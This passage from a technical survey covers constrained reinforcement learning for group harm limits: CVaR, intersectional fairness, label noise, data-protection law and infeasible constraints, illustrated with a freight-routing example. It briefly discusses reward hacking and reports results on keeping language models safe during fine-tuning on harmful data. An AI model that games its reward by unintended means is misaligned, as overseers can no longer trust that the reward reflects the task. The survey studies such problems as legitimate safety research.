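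CVaR accounts for severity, whereas a limit on the probability of a bad case counts a harm of 80 the same as a harm of 8. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, RA-RLHF, that uses CVaR to suppress rare but severely toxic answers. RA-RLHF fixes the degree of caution during training, while the paper's own method trains one model whose caution the user can adjust afterwards. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies tail-risk constraints to language-model agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

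Entesari and Fazlyab limit how often a model gets worse. For each of a set of safe example answers, they measure the loss $\Delta_i$, the fall in the logarithm of the answer's probability since training began. At most a share $\alpha$ of the examples may lose more than $\tau$. This count jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, which gives training no slope to follow, so they use a stricter condition that changes smoothly enough:

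$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\; 1 + \beta(\Delta_i - \tau)\big) \le \alpha.$$

In the main experiments, $\tau = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. The term inside the maximum is then $10\Delta_i$, so the average of $\max(0, \Delta_i)$ may not exceed 0.005. This is a limit on a rectified cost, much like RePO's but slightly looser, so improvements on some examples cannot offset losses on others.

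The constraint preserved the starting level of safety, which was not always high. When Qwen-3.5-4B was trained to classify film reviews on data that was half harmful, it gave harmful answers to 34.0 per cent of harmful prompts with the constraint and 54.6 per cent with no defence, compared with 35.0 per cent before this training. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 78.6 per cent of the prompts before training on the harmful data, and to about the same share after training with the constraint.

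### Harm to people on no list

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) argues that constraints reduce reward hacking, the pursuit of reward by unintended means, because training penalises or rules out attempts to gain reward by breaking a limit. The paper tests learned constraints in a small text-based navigation game. The argument holds for harm that a limit covers, but a limit can also push harm towards people no limit covers.

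Suppose lorries can also take route E, through a village outside the city. Route E earns 9 and does a harm of 8 to the villagers, who belong to neither group. With limits of 2 for groups 1 and 2, the best policy uses A on a quarter of nights and E on the rest. This policy earns an average of 9.25 and meets both limits, but the village suffers an average harm of 6. Tightening the city's limits increases that harm by sending more lorries through the village, and with limits of zero they all go that way.

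The city can treat everyone outside the named groups as one more group. With a limit of 2 for the village, the best policy uses all four routes equally and earns 7.75. The extra limit requires somebody to measure harm outside the city and, like any pooled limit, gives a small village little protection.

The displacement in this example follows from the arithmetic, not from an experiment. The closest experiment is Song and colleagues' river simulation, where a limit on one task left another unprotected.

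### Refusing service to people at high risk

A policy can also lower a group's recorded harm by not serving the members most likely to be harmed. Suppose a clinic's system earns one unit of reward for each patient it treats, and no more than 5 per cent of the patients it treats from each group may have complications. One group has 80 members with a 2 per cent risk of complications and 20 with a 30 per cent risk. Treating everybody would give a complication rate of 7.6 per cent, so the policy that earns the most reward within the limit treats all the low-risk patients and nine of the others, for a recorded rate of 4.8 per cent.

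Now suppose half of the high-risk patients would come to serious harm without treatment. On average, 5.5 of the 11 patients the system turns away are then seriously harmed. The true rate of harm across the group is 9.8 per cent, higher than if the clinic had treated everybody. The limit causes this extra harm because it counts only harm to patients the clinic treats.

The first defence is to count harm to every member of a group, whether or not the system serves them. No policy can then get the rate below 7.6 per cent, so the designer learns that the 5 per cent limit cannot be met. The second is to set a minimum level of service for each group, such as a minimum share of high-risk patients treated.

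The example is again a derivation, but fine-tuning experiments show that low harm can go with poor service. On school mathematics problems with half the training data harmful, Entesari and Fazlyab found these results for Qwen-3.5-4B:

| Method | Harmful answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| No defence | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% |
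| Their constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% |

AsFT and SafeLoRA kept harm low, but the models trained with them did not learn the task. The constrained method was almost as safe and got about twice as many answers right, though its accuracy varied by 11 percentage points between runs. None of these methods denied service to particular people, so the experiment shows only that a harm rate is a poor guide unless it is reported alongside the service provided.

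*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) presents a method for choosing the prompt of a guardrail, a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot. The filter here is a language model that follows a written prompt. Among the prompts that keep the risk below a set level, the method looks for the one that lets through the most harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would score zero. But the objective counts all harmless requests together, so the filter could still block one small group's requests far more often than everyone else's. Preventing that would require a separate minimum for each group on the share of harmless requests let through.

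## Which groups should have a limit

The villagers on route E suffered because the city had set limits only for groups 1 and 2. Any list of groups can leave people out, so the choice of groups matters as much as the limits themselves. A designer can use the groups that discrimination law protects, name the people exposed to a particular harm, let an algorithm search for badly treated groups, or protect every group above a given size without naming any.

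### Ways to choose the groups

Reuel and Ma note that developers in many developed countries already have a legal duty not to discriminate by gender, race or religion. Setting limits for these legally protected groups gives the limits public backing and stops a designer from picking whichever groups make the system look good. But the harm may have little to do with membership in these groups. Suppose two ethnic groups, X and Y, each live half in district 1 and half in district 2. A night on either route A or route B then does an average harm of 4 to each ethnic group. With a limit of 2 for each ethnic group, the best policy uses A on half of all nights and the ring road on the rest. A pooled limit of 2 gives the same policy, and the people of district 2 again suffer a harm of 4.

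Groups 1 and 2 in the freight example are defined by exposure, which depends on where the lorries go. Such groups fit the harm closely, and an address is easier to record than a religion. Reuel and Ma describe work on robot assistants by Zhu and colleagues that also starts from particular problems, such as a robot that responds less readily to people with sensitive identities or comes dangerously close to them. Zhu and colleagues measure a gap for each of four problems and average them, so three small gaps can hide a large one in danger. A separate limit for each problem would avoid this. Defining groups by exposure, however, requires somebody to know in advance who is exposed, and often the evidence is an earlier injury. Exposure also changes with the policy, as it did when lorries began to use route E.

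A search can find groups that nobody suspected, but it can also find meaningless ones. For example, the people an imperfect classifier misclassifies are always a group it treats badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, therefore search only among groups that a simple rule can define from recorded traits. Even then, the result may be hard to explain to the public, and unrecorded traits can't be used to define a group. Protecting every group above a given size doesn't require recorded traits, but it means protecting many groups that don't exist in any social sense.

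These methods work well together. A city could set limits for the exposed districts, check the harm to legally protected groups, and search for any groups it had missed. It would add a newly found group only after fresh data confirmed the harm.

### Limits that miss the intersections

Suppose men of ethnic group X and women of ethnic group Y live in district 2, everyone else lives in district 1, and the four combinations of sex and ethnic group are equally common. The city sets a harm limit of 2 each for men, women, X and Y. Routes A and B each cause an average harm of 4 to each of these four groups, so the best policy again uses A on half of all nights. The table shows the harm.

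| | Ethnic group X | Ethnic group Y | Both ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Women | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Men and women | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Harm is exactly at the limit in all four groups, but twice the limit in two of their four intersections. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral boundaries to favour one party. In their example, a classifier approves only black men and white women. It therefore approves half of all men, women, black people and white people, but no black women. This can happen without anyone intending it, as in the freight example, where the optimiser produces it because route A pays more than route B.

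Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which common fairness algorithms often satisfied their constraints for broad groups but substantially violated them for intersections of those groups.

One remedy is to set a limit for each intersection. If all four cells of the table stay at or below 2, so do the averages for men, women, X and Y. But ten yes-or-no traits give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ full intersections, or 59,049 groups if any trait can be left unspecified. In a population of 10,000, a full intersection would have about ten members on average, and a group needs at least 59 to pass even the most lenient test of a 5 per cent limit.

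Kearns and colleagues respond by giving small groups more leeway. Their condition is

$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g) \le \gamma,$$

where $\alpha(g)$ is the group's share of the population, $\beta(g)$ the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate, and $\gamma$ the tolerance. With $\gamma = 0.01$, half the population may differ by 2 percentage points and a tenth of it by 10, while a group with a 1 per cent share has no protection at all. This makes reliable estimates possible for many groups at once, but protection again depends on a group's size, as it does under a pooled limit.

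Finding the worst violation is also computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance. If a rule based on protected traits can predict a classifier's decisions, the people it picks out are a group that the classifier treats differently. In the approval example, race alone and gender alone predict no better than chance, but guessing that only black men get approval is right for 75 per cent of people.

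Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always solve this learning problem, even for simple combinations of traits. But ordinary methods such as regression often predict well in practice, and the designer can use them as auditors. Kearns and colleagues did so on a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes. They obtained classifiers that had roughly equal false positive rates across a very large class of groups and still made useful predictions. An auditor of this kind may miss a violation, so an audit that finds none does not prove that there are none.

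### Handling very many groups with an oracle

Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, extend this approach to sequential decisions. Each state has a list of traits, and $g(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ belongs to group $g$ and 0 otherwise. A group collects the reward earned in its own states, and the policy must maximise total reward while giving every group at least a minimum:

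$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\,g(s_t)\Big] \ge \alpha \;\text{ for every group } g.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the minimum reward. Eaton and colleagues note that each group could have its own.

Ordinary multiplier training would need one multiplier for each group. Eaton and colleagues instead set up a game between a learner, which chooses policies, and a regulator, which chooses groups. In the version they tested, each round has three steps:

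1. The regulator finds the group furthest below its minimum under the average of the policies so far. It puts a fixed weight on that group, or no weight if every group has enough.
2. The learner solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which reward earned in the chosen groups' states counts for more, using the average of the regulator's weights so far.
3. The new policy and the new weight enter the two averages.

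The regulator relies on an oracle, a procedure the theory assumes is available. Given a number $c(s)$ for each state, the oracle returns the group with the lowest $\sum_s g(s)\,c(s)$, so the designer doesn't have to list the groups. This works because all groups share one reward signal and differ only in which states belong to them. The approach would not fit a problem where each group has its own unrelated harm signal.

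A limit on average harm does fit if the designer uses the excess $h - d$ as the signal and looks for the group with the highest total. In the gerrymandering table, men of group X are a quarter of the population and exceed the limit by 2, so their total excess is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The total for all men is zero, so the oracle would return one of the two overburdened intersections. Small groups again get weaker protection, because the solution is approximate and the error applies to the total. If the total may be wrong by 0.01, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population can exceed its limit by one unit per member.

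When the states are few enough to list, the bound on the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so squaring the number of groups at most doubles it. The bound also grows with the sixth power of the number of states, so doubling the states can multiply it by 64. For larger problems, the proof assumes a second oracle that solves ordinary reinforcement learning problems and a small separator set, which is a set of states where any two groups differ on at least one state. For example, if each group is defined by which of ten traits it requires, ten states form a separator set when each lacks a different one of the traits and has the other nine. Without a small separator set, the game described above still converges in the limit but may take exponentially long.

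All three results apply to a mixture of policies, so they allow error cancellation. Eaton and colleagues suggest counting only the positive part of each violation, as strong regret does.

Their experiment was much smaller than the problems their theory covers. An agent moved around a network whose nodes fell into three separate groups, with rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step. Without constraints, the best policy was to go to a node in the richest group and stay there. With a minimum average reward of 0.04 for each group, the method met all three minimums within a few rounds. Meeting them must reduce the total reward from nearly 0.3 to at most 0.2 per step. The experiment shows that the game can work with three separate groups, but it doesn't test whether the game works with a thousand overlapping ones.

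### A criterion that covers all groups without a list

Ebadian, Freeman and Shah, in *Harm Ratio*, take a different approach, which needs neither traits nor an oracle for groups. Here "harm" means that the system holds some people back for the sake of others. Let $u_i(o)$ be person $i$'s utility, a non-negative measure of how well outcome $o$ suits them. An outcome has a group harm ratio of 1 if there are no groups $S$ and $T$ and no alternative $o'$ such that

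$$\frac{|S|}{|S \cup T|}\,u_i(o') \ge u_i(o) \;\text{ for everyone in } S,$$

with at least one strict inequality, and everyone outside both groups does at least as well under $o'$. If $S$ and $T$ are separate and equally large, $S$ has a valid complaint only if the alternative would at least double the utility of all its members, and more than double it for someone, while hurting nobody outside $T$. The condition applies to every possible pair of groups.

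Ebadian and colleagues prove that maximising the product of everyone's utilities, known as Nash welfare, achieves a ratio of 1 under mild conditions, which randomised policies over a fixed set of actions meet. Suppose each district counts as one person, with the outcomes from the worst-group example as utilities: (10, 2) for route A, (0, 8) for B and (4, 4) for C. The product is highest when the city uses A on two thirds of nights and B on the rest, which gives utilities of (6.67, 4).

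The harms under this policy are (2.67, 5.33), both above 2. The best policy under harm limits of 2 gives each district a utility of 4.5, but it fails the criterion because splitting the nights equally between A and B would give both 5. The group harm ratio measures whether a group could fairly claim more, given what others receive. It doesn't cap harm, and it requires an exchange rate between freight and sleep, so it can't replace a limit, though it may be a useful check on a policy.

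Computing it may also be hard. For dividing indivisible goods, Ebadian and colleagues show that even checking the version for pairs of individuals is coNP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient general method.

### Missing and uncertain labels

Researchers who study fair reinforcement learning commonly assume that the system can observe everyone's group and that no one changes group during training. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, and cite evidence that hiding group membership from the system does little to make it fair. In practice, designers often have to infer membership from a proxy such as a surname or postcode.

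Suppose 80 per cent of the people labelled as group 2 belong to it and the rest belong to group 1. If the mislabelled people are typical of their groups, group 2's recorded harm is $0.8\,J_2 + 0.2\,J_1$. In the usual freight solution, both groups suffer a harm of 2, so the errors make no difference. But if roadworks close route B, group 1 suffers no harm, and group 2's recorded harm is only 80 per cent of its true harm. The best policy then uses route A on five sixteenths of nights instead of a quarter, and group 2's true harm is 2.5.

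The designer can correct for this by lowering the recorded limit to 1.6, but only if the error rate is known and unrelated to harm. If the proxy mostly misses the people who live closest to the road, 1.6 is still too high. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) addresses fairness with unreliable labels by using robust optimisation, which guards against a range of possible errors.

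*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses no group labels. The designer chooses only the smallest share of the population that a protected group can make up. Training then minimises the worst average loss across all distributions of users within a set distance of the real one. That distance is large enough to include every group of at least the chosen share. In effect, training minimises the average of $\max(0,\, \text{loss} - \eta)^2$, which ignores losses below a threshold $\eta$ and gives the most weight to the people with the highest losses.

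For harm, the simplest version of this idea is a CVaR limit applied to people instead of nights, which bounds the average harm among the worst-affected share of residents. For example, the light sleepers in group 2 make up a quarter of the city and lose an average of 4 units a night, although their group meets its limit of 2. This would violate a limit of 2 on the average loss among the worst-affected fifth of residents, and nobody would have to define a light sleeper to apply that limit. To meet it, the city must cut its use of A from a quarter of nights to an eighth, which lowers the reward from 6.5 to 5.75.

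The calculation requires each resident's average over many nights. With only one yes-or-no outcome per person, the method cannot distinguish a badly treated group from people who were unlucky. If everyone has the same 5 per cent chance of being wrongly refused a loan, half of the worst-affected tenth will have been refused, and that tenth will look like a group with a 50 per cent harm rate. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the bound can be loose in such cases and call their approach unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions. A cluster of false records can also resemble a minority with high losses.

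Their results were better in settings where people repeatedly choose whether to keep using a service. In a simulation with two initially equal groups, small random differences caused one group to shrink, which made the system less accurate for that group and drove away more of its members. Under ordinary training, accuracy for the shrinking group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. The robust method kept accuracy at about 80 per cent.

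Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text autocompletion on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They collected feedback from 1,000 assignments on a crowdworking site and used it to simulate how the user population would change over time. Compared with ordinary training, the robust method raised median satisfaction with the African-American English task from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 70 to 85 per cent. Results for Standard American English fell slightly. The participants copied tweets assigned to them and did not necessarily speak the dialect of those tweets.

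### People who change group or belong to several

Harm can change who belongs to a group. If the light sleepers move out of district 2, the remaining residents sleep through the noise, and the group's recorded harm falls to zero. The city could then send every lorry through the district without exceeding the limit. A designer can prevent this by fixing the list of members at the start of a period and counting the losses of people who leave, including the cost of moving. The list has to be updated at the start of each period to protect new residents too.

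Belonging to several groups is less of a problem. A man of ethnic group X counts towards the averages for men and for X. During multiplier training, harm to him is weighted by the sum of both groups' multipliers, each divided by the size of its group. But the limits don't protect him individually. He can suffer a harm of 4 while both groups meet their limits, as the gerrymandering table shows.

### The law on group data

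To measure harm by ethnicity, religion or health, a designer needs data in the special categories of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which forbids processing such data unless an exception applies. Sex, age and address are not in these categories, so a limit for each district or age group is legally simpler than one for each ethnic group.

The European Union (EU) widened the exceptions in 2026, when Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 4a to the EU's AI Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice, and they must restrict reuse of the data, keep it secure and delete it once they have corrected the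 bias. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026 and adds that the legal basis now covers providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The amended Article 2(7), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), otherwise leaves the GDPR unaffected.

The European Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but legislators restored the strict one. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data-protection bodies had asked for the strict test in January. Caroli (2026) writes that civil-society groups opposed the wider exception because it could encourage more collection of sensitive data, while legislators considered reducing bias a public interest comparable to data protection. The duty to delete the data may be the main difficulty for per-group limits. Developers can delete the data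 after a pre-release test, but multipliers that keep changing after deployment require new group data for as long as the system runs.

In the United States, federal policy has moved against limits that depend on group outcomes. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it hurts one group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate this liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Department of Justice removed disparate-impact provisions from its own regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Neither step could repeal statutes such as the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into employment law and lets employees sue without an agency's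 support.

The same Act forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups face the same standard of proof as anyone else in workplace discrimination claims. An employer whose system favours applicants from one ethnic group to meet that group's limit could therefore face a claim from applicants from other groups. Measuring harm by group but choosing a policy that does not take group membership as an input is probably safer than giving each group its own rule.

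Exposure groups do not remove the risk entirely. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned recipients of federal money against using neutral criteria, such as geography, as a substitute for race. A city that protects district 2 because lorries cross it has a stronger position than one that chose it for its ethnic make-up.

### Why not give each person a limit?

People suffer harm as individuals, and a group's average can hide the harm to any one member. If every resident's expected harm were at most 2, every group's average would be too, and nobody would have to decide which groups should have a limit. Gerrymandering the groups would be impossible, and the city would not need to record anyone's ethnicity.

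Limits for each person are very hard to verify. The city used 1,000 nights of data to get a margin of 0.31 units for a whole group. It would need that much data for every resident, which would take nearly three years to collect. Many harms, such as a wrongly refused transplant, may happen to a person only once. The designer can then estimate the person's risk only from the outcomes of similar people, and deciding who counts as similar means choosing groups again. Kearns and colleagues similarly note that individual fairness has attractive guarantees but seems to require stronger assumptions about the people or the setting.

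Comparisons between individuals can also miss collective harm. In an example by Ebadian and colleagues, one outcome gives three people utilities of (1, 1, 0) and the only alternative gives them (0.1, 0.1, 1). The first outcome passes their test for pairs of individuals, because the alternative would hurt two people instead of one, but it fails the group version of the test.

A limit on harm to the worst-affected share of people can range from a pooled limit, when the share is 100 per cent, to a limit for every individual, when the share is one person. A designer can lower the share as far as the records allow, which may be quite far for nightly sleep monitors and hardly at all for one-off medical decisions.

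## What to do when the limits cannot all be met

Each additional limit can only shrink the set of permitted policies, and eventually none may be left. In the freight example, this happens if the ring road, C, closes. Every lorry must then take route A or route B, so the harms to the two groups always sum to 8, while a limit of 2 for each group allows a total of at most 4.

### How training hides the problem

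Multiplier training keeps running as usual when the limits cannot all be met. With a step size of 0.05, its first seven rounds are the same as when the ring road was open, because that run did not use the road until round 8. After that, the multipliers never settle.

| Rounds completed | Multipliers for groups 1 and 2 | Average harm so far | Average reward so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1, 1.0 | (4, 4) | 9 |
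| 100 | 10.1, 10.0 | (4, 4) | 9 |
| 1,000 | 100.1, 100.0 | (4, 4) | 9 |

In each round, one multiplier rises by 0.3 and the other falls by 0.1, so their sum grows by 0.2, or four times the step size, without limit. The choice of route depends only on the difference between the multipliers, which stays small, so training alternates between A and B. An engineer who plots only reward and harm sees steady averages and a reward above the 6.5 the city earned with the ring road.

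Strömberg, Önnheim and colleagues (2018), in *Ergodic, primal convergence in dual subgradient schemes for convex programming, II*, analyse multiplier methods with shrinking step sizes on convex problems that have no feasible solution. They show that the sum of squared violations at the average solution approaches its minimum. In a linear programme, the average solution also approaches the best objective value among the solutions that achieve this minimum. The multipliers grow in proportion to the remaining violations. In the paper's numerical example, these violations are 0.4 and 0.2, so the first multiplier grows twice as fast as the second.

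A multiplier method therefore produces a compromise even if nobody specified one, and Strömberg and colleagues show that rescaling a constraint changes it. Suppose the city records group 2's lost sleep in units half as large, so that a night on route A counts as 16 and the limit as 4. Training now uses A on 35 per cent of nights, and in the old units the harms are (5.2, 2.8) instead of (4, 4). With the original units, if group 1's multiplier has twice the step size of group 2's, the harms become about (3.3, 4.7). Such settings mainly affect the speed and stability of training when the limits are feasible, but here they determine how much sleep each group loses.

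Most convergence proofs don't cover this case, because they assume the Slater condition, as Jeong and colleagues do.

### Detecting infeasible limits

If the transition probabilities are known and the number of states is manageable, a designer can check before training whether the limits can all be met. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári points out that a linear programme can determine in polynomial time whether any occupancy measure meets all the limits, if the problem is numerically well behaved. For a single limit, the designer can simply find the policy with the lowest harm and compare that harm with the limit.

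When no policy is feasible, the linear programme also supplies a proof, called a certificate. It consists of non-negative weights $y_g$ for which

$$\min_\pi \sum_g y_g\,J_g(\pi) \;>\; \sum_g y_g\,d_g.$$

Every policy's weighted harm then exceeds the weighted total of the limits, so every policy breaks at least one limit. In the freight example, with weights of 1 and 1, the lowest possible weighted harm is 8, while the limits total 4. Anyone can check a certificate by solving one ordinary MDP, without trusting the original calculation.

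The groups with positive weights are the ones whose limits conflict. If the depot residents, who lose 5 units of sleep whatever the lorries do, also had a limit of 2, a weight on that group alone would be a certificate that its limit is impossible on its own, because 5 is more than 2. The city could meet group 1's limit or group 2's, but not both. There may be several certificates, so a designer with many groups should remove the limits in one conflict and test the rest again.

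Multipliers that grow without end can also provide a certificate. After two rounds, the freight multipliers are 0.3 and 0.2. Used as weights, they give a weighted harm of at least 1.6, while the limits allow 1.0. This proves that the limits cannot all be met, long before the multipliers become large. *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming* (2021) proves that, in a widely used linear programming method, the steady drift of a diverging solution similarly yields a certificate.

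It also helps to know how far the limits are from being feasible. If all groups share one limit, the smallest that any policy can meet is the value of the worst-group problem for harm, which is 4 here. If the limits differ between groups, the designer can instead find the smallest amount that, when added to every limit, makes it possible to meet them all.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the designer has to look for signs during training that the limits cannot all be met. One sign is that the sum of the multipliers passes a ceiling. Suppose the designer trains with every limit loosened by $\varepsilon$. A policy that met the original limits would have room of at least $\varepsilon$ under the looser ones, so the best multipliers could sum to at most the range of possible rewards divided by $\varepsilon$. Routes A and B earn 10 and 8, so with limits of 2.5 instead of 2 the ceiling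 is $2/0.5 = 4$. At the usual step size, the sum passes 4 after 26 rounds. This suggests that the original limits cannot all be met but does not prove it, because training can overshoot the ceiling for a while even when they can. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) uses a bound of this kind to learn policies that may exceed each limit by a small stated amount.

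A multiplier that never falls can also wrongly suggest that the limits cannot all be met. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), the constraint requires a nonnegative quantity to average zero, so the multiplier cannot fall even if a feasible policy exists. In a simulated driving task, early increases in the multiplier stayed in place and made the policy too cautious. Allowing a small violation let the multiplier fall.

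Checking feasibility becomes NP-hard if the designer bans randomisation. Szepesvári proves this using a network of $N$ towns, where the states are towns, the actions are roads, and the system earns 1 each time it leaves a chosen town. A deterministic policy that visits every town once before returning has an expected return of $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, and no other deterministic policy has that return. An upper and a lower limit can together require exactly this return, so two limits are enough to make the check as hard as deciding whether such a round trip exists, which is a classic NP-hard problem. Szepesvári also cites a result by Eugene Feinberg that checking feasibility is NP-hard if the limits use different discount factors and their number grows with the number of states. A designer who discounts each group's harm at its own rate may therefore no longer have an easy way to check feasibility.

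### Who bears the excess

Once the city knows it must break a limit, it has to choose which one and by how much. The table compares some rules for choosing a policy when the ring road is closed.

| Rule | Share of A | Reward | Harm to groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total excess, ties broken by reward | 3/4 | 9.5 | (2, 6) |
| Smallest sum of squared excesses | 1/2 | 9 | (4, 4) |
| Smallest worst excess | 1/2 | 9 | (4, 4) |
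| Group 1's limit first | 3/4 | 9.5 | (2, 6) |
| Group 2's limit first | 1/4 | 8.5 | (6, 2) |

The total excess is 4 in every row, as it is for any policy that uses route A on between a quarter and three quarters of nights. Under the first rule, the choice among these policies therefore depends on reward. Route A earns a higher reward, and group 2 bears the entire excess because of where it lives.

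Squaring each group's excess over its limit makes each further unit count for more than the last, so minimising the sum of squares spreads the excess across groups. This suits harms such as lost sleep, where the damage grows faster than the amount. But the split may be unequal if the designer also weights each group by its size. If group 2 makes up a tenth of the population, minimising the weighted sum of squares gives harms of (2.4, 5.6). Small groups then lose the protection that separate limits were meant to give them.

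A priority order makes sense when some limits protect people from much worse harm than others. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) show how to enforce one in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*. Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert's actions. Their method gives each constraint its own penalty strength, which also sets how fast its multiplier changes, and shrinks the less important constraint's strength relative to the other's. In convex problems, if the important constraint can be met by itself, training provably satisfies it, then minimises the violation of the other, and only then imitates the expert as closely as it can.

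A test of this approach used a simulated car that sometimes had to brake for a pedestrian. One constraint limited total acceleration and the other required enough braking to stop in time. In some emergencies, the car could not satisfy both.

| Method | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert driver | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both constraints equal | 14% |
| Pedestrian safety first | 0% |

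With the two constraints treated equally, the car broke both, though by less than the expert did. Choosing which to prioritize was easy here because a collision is much worse than hard braking. When the two limits protect different people from the same harm, as in the freight example, there is no comparable reason to rank them.

A designer can also refuse to deploy anything, for example when a pre-release test returns "no solution found". But without the ring road, any routing the city falls back on also breaks a limit. Refusal is most useful when the problem then goes back to people who can change what the system can do.

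Adding safer actions is the only response that removes the conflict. The certificate shows that the city needs at least one route with a combined harm of 4 or less to meet the limits, because every policy's combined harm is an average of its routes' combined harms. Reopening the ring road on half of all nights would be enough. Lorries that halved the harm on both routes would also be enough, and would allow harms of (2, 2) and a reward of 9.

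Doing nothing is not always safe. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) observes that a "void" action, which spends nothing, satisfies every budget constraint, whereas more general constraints can conflict with one another. A clinic can avoid all treatment complications by treating nobody, but would then break any limit on harm from untreated illness.

### Relaxing limits at a stated cost

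The rules above decide how to break the limits without weighing the excess against reward. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, choose the policy and the limits together. In the notation for harm limits, their problem is

$$\max_{\pi,\,\xi}\; J_R(\pi) - h(\xi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_g(\pi) \le d_g + \xi_g \;\text{ for every group } g,$$

where $\xi_g$ is the amount by which training loosens group $g$'s limit and $h$ is a cost of loosening that the designer states in advance. At the solution, which they call a resilient equilibrium, loosening any limit slightly further would cost as much as it earned in reward. The marginal cost of loosening each limit therefore equals its multiplier. The idea comes from supervised learning, where Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, applied it to image classification and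 to federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data.

The multipliers now settle because the Slater condition only has to hold for some loosened version of the limits. Ding and colleagues use the cost $h(\xi) = \alpha\sum_g \xi_g^2$ in their experiments. The table shows the resulting harms in the freight example.

| $\alpha$ | Harms, ring road closed | Harms, ring road open |
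|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (3.38, 4.63) | (3.38, 4.63) |
| 1 | (3.94, 4.06) | (2.25, 2.38) |
| 10 | (3.99, 4.01) | (2.03, 2.04) |

With the ring road closed, a large $\alpha$ gives nearly the same result as minimising squared excess, while a small $\alpha$ shifts harm towards group 2 to gain reward. With the ring road open, the city could meet both limits, but training still loosens them, which is the usual weakness of a squared penalty (last column). At $\alpha = 0.1$ the city never uses the ring road.

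A different cost can prevent this. Suppose the designer adds $\xi_1 + \xi_2$ to the quadratic cost and allows only loosening, not tightening. Each unit of loosening then adds at least 1 to the cost. This exceeds the multipliers of 1/2 and 3/4 with the ring road open, so both limits stay at 2. With the road closed, the loosening always totals 4, so the new term is the same however the loosening is divided, and the harms are those in the middle column. With either cost, the designer must set an exchange rate between reward and harm above the limit, as with a price on harm. An advantage over silent failure is that training outputs the loosened limits, so the city can publish them and residents can object.

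Ding and colleagues provide two algorithms. For the first, the average shortfall in reward and the average violation of the loosened limits shrink as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Because the guarantee covers only averages, errors in some rounds can cancel errors in others. The second is an optimistic method whose last policy converges under stricter assumptions about the cost and the best policy.

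They tested both algorithms on small simulated problems, including two versions of the monitoring problem in which the starting minimum times could not all be met. In the larger version, training without relaxation produced a policy that did not monitor the main area. The resilient policy divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward. In the original three-location version, the algorithms relaxed one requirement more than the other even though the cost formula treated them alike. None of the experiments used a neural network or involved harm to people.

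### Conflicts that exist only in training

Training can look just as stuck when a feasible policy does exist. Suppose the ring road, C, is open, but the current policy uses it on only 1 per cent of nights and uses A and B on 49.5 per cent each. In a softmax policy with one score per route, the gradient for a route shrinks with that route's probability. The gradients of the two groups' harms therefore point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.999, and reducing one group's harm seems to require raising the other's. Moving towards the ring road would reduce both, but averaging the two gradients gives a step less than a fiftieth as long as either of them.

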